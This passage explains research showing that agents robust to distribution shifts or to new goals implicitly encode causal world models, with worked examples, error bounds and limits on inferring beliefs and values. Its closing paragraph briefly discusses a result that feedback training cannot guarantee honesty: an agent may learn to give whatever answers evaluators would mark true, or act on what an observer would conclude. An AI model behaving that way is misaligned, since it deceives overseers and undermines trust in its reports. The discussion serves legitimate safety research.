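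The result can still apply to an agent that detects changes for itself, if it keeps its regret low. Being told about a change makes the task easier, so Richens and Everitt argue that an agent that has to detect the change needs at least the same causal knowledge as one that is told.

How the agent finds its new policies also matters. Richens and Everitt have in mind agents that adapt without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She has to choose well from the start, without experimenting, so she must bring the relevant causal knowledge with her. Another doctor could reach the same policies by trying treatments at random in each new ward. An observer could recover the same causal model from those policies, but this doctor would have learned some of it in the wards. Similarly,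 if someone retrained the mouse after every change to the maze, its policies would reflect everything the training runs had discovered, but no single trained mouse would have to know all of it.

The theorem also limits what a program can learn from data. Suppose the program has records of a symptom and a disease, and the frequencies fit a causal arrow in either direction. If a method could produce good policies for every local intervention from these records alone, an observer could use the policies to find the arrow's direction. But the records do not determine the direction, so the method would need further assumptions or data.

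Few real agents could handle every local intervention on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect that the behaviour of an agent that can handle only some of these interventions would still reveal part of the causal model.

### Actions that change the environment

The condition that decisions do not affect the environment holds for a program that labels images, but not for a robot that moves objects. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this condition. In one example, a program controls a lawn sprinkler. It receives the month as input, which affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler can wet the grass. The program gains points for wet grass and loses points for using the sprinkler.

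Their workshop paper describes the procedure for such tasks. The observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and with what probabilities. For the sprinkler, that means knowing how likely the grass is to be wet with and without the sprinkler, in both dry and rainy weather. The procedure recovers only the causal relations in the rest of the diagram.

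The procedure can also handle several agents. The observer studies one agent that adapts perfectly and treats the other agents' decisions as chance variables. The observer can then use the recovered causal model to calculate the best policy for every agent. But the other agents must keep their decision rules fixed during the study. If they also adapted to each intervention, as the firm and the worker did in the hiring game, the observer could mistake a change in their rules for a change in the environment.

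For tasks that unfold over time, the observer can study two consecutive steps and apply the result to all later ones, as long as the environment's rules stay the same. Ceriscioli and Mohan give an example in which the rules change. A program irrigates a farm, but rain saturates the soil for part of the year. An observer who studied two days in the rainy season would conclude that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture.

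The procedure assumes the agent always chooses the best policy, and Ceriscioli and Mohan were still working on a version that tolerates regret. The work required also rises steeply with the size of the diagram, because the observer may have to set the variables to every combination of values, and twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations.

### New goals instead of new environments

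An observer can also leave the environment alone and give the agent different goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that this can reveal the effects of the agent's actions. "World model" has several meanings (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Here it means an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Because the agent sees the whole state, this conditional probability is also the effect of the action. The theorem therefore recovers the arrows leaving the decision, which Ceriscioli and Mohan's procedure needs as an input.

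The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. In a simplified example, the mouse on the icy floor ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. Suppose it must choose right 20 times, and can aim to end up on the right either more than k times or at most k times. A mouse that wants to succeed picks "more than k" if k is 14 or less, and "at most k" if k is 15 or more. An observer who sees it switch at 15 can estimate the probability as 15/20 = 0.75.

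The theorem covers finite environments whose rules do not change and in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent must handle goals made up of as many as n steps. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability P̂ then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a true probability of 0.75, the error is at most 0.06 if the agent always does as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps. The same limit holds for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, if it achieves that on goals of up to 1,001 steps. The guarantee is weakest for rare events, because an error of 0.01 is ten times a probability of 0.001.

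We can infer the probability that an action has a given result only if the agent pursues long goals. If the agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its policy doesn't limit any single probability. For example, if a mouse goes right to reach the right-hand side, we can infer only that going right works at least as often as going left. Both might work nearly every time or hardly ever.

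Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents could handle. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent only partly observes. It also shows that goals built from just two different sub-goals are enough.

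Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to cope with new environments than to cope with new goals. Suppose a state consists of two variables, X and Y, that change at the same moment. To plan for any goal, the agent needs the probability of each combination of values after each action. It doesn't need to know whether X affects Y or Y affects X, and the probabilities are usually consistent with either. If someone were about to intervene on X, however, the agent would need to know the direction of the effect.

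### Beliefs, values and what the agent stores

In both theorems, the agent's performance is measured in the real environment, so its behaviour reveals that environment. An agent with false beliefs can behave just as consistently. If the doctor wrongly believes that B cures 70 per cent of severe cases, she will switch to B when only 29 per cent of patients are severe. An observer who assumed that she was choosing well would misjudge how well the treatments work, although her switching point would accurately reflect her beliefs. For this case, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent does well according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true.

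The observer also has to know what the agent wants. A doctor with accurate beliefs who values curing a severe case twice as much as curing a mild one will switch at 25 per cent. An observer who thought she valued them equally would conclude that A's advantage in mild cases is one-third of B's in severe ones, when it is two-thirds. Richens and colleagues say that any two of the environment, the goal and the policy can help to determine the third. Neither theorem lets an observer infer both the goal and the model from behaviour alone. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, connects the question of how far behaviour reveals goals and beliefs with the problem of steering AI systems.

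An observer may be able to work out a causal model from an agent's policies even if the agent contains no such model. Suppose the doctor follows a card that reads "use A if fewer than 40 per cent of patients are severe, otherwise use B". Anyone can calculate the ratio of the treatments' advantages from the card, but the card states only a threshold. A long enough list of such instructions would determine the whole causal model without stating any causal relations. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They claim that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

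To find out whether a system stores and uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues examined a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside its training data. This is direct evidence that the network used the representation. Such methods can also find knowledge that doesn't show in a system's behaviour, for instance when the system models its environment well but plans badly.

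Friedl and colleagues proved a result that limits what we can learn by asking a system what it believes. If training gives feedback on an agent's behaviour and does not favour one fully capable agent over another, it cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. The agent might instead learn to give whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true. For the weather system, an honest agent and one that answers this way agree about the temperature, which the evaluators can check, but may disagree about whether the sun shone. Inferring a model from switching points does not rely on honest answers, but it does rely on knowing the utility function, so it could go wrong if the agent cared about what the observer would conclude.
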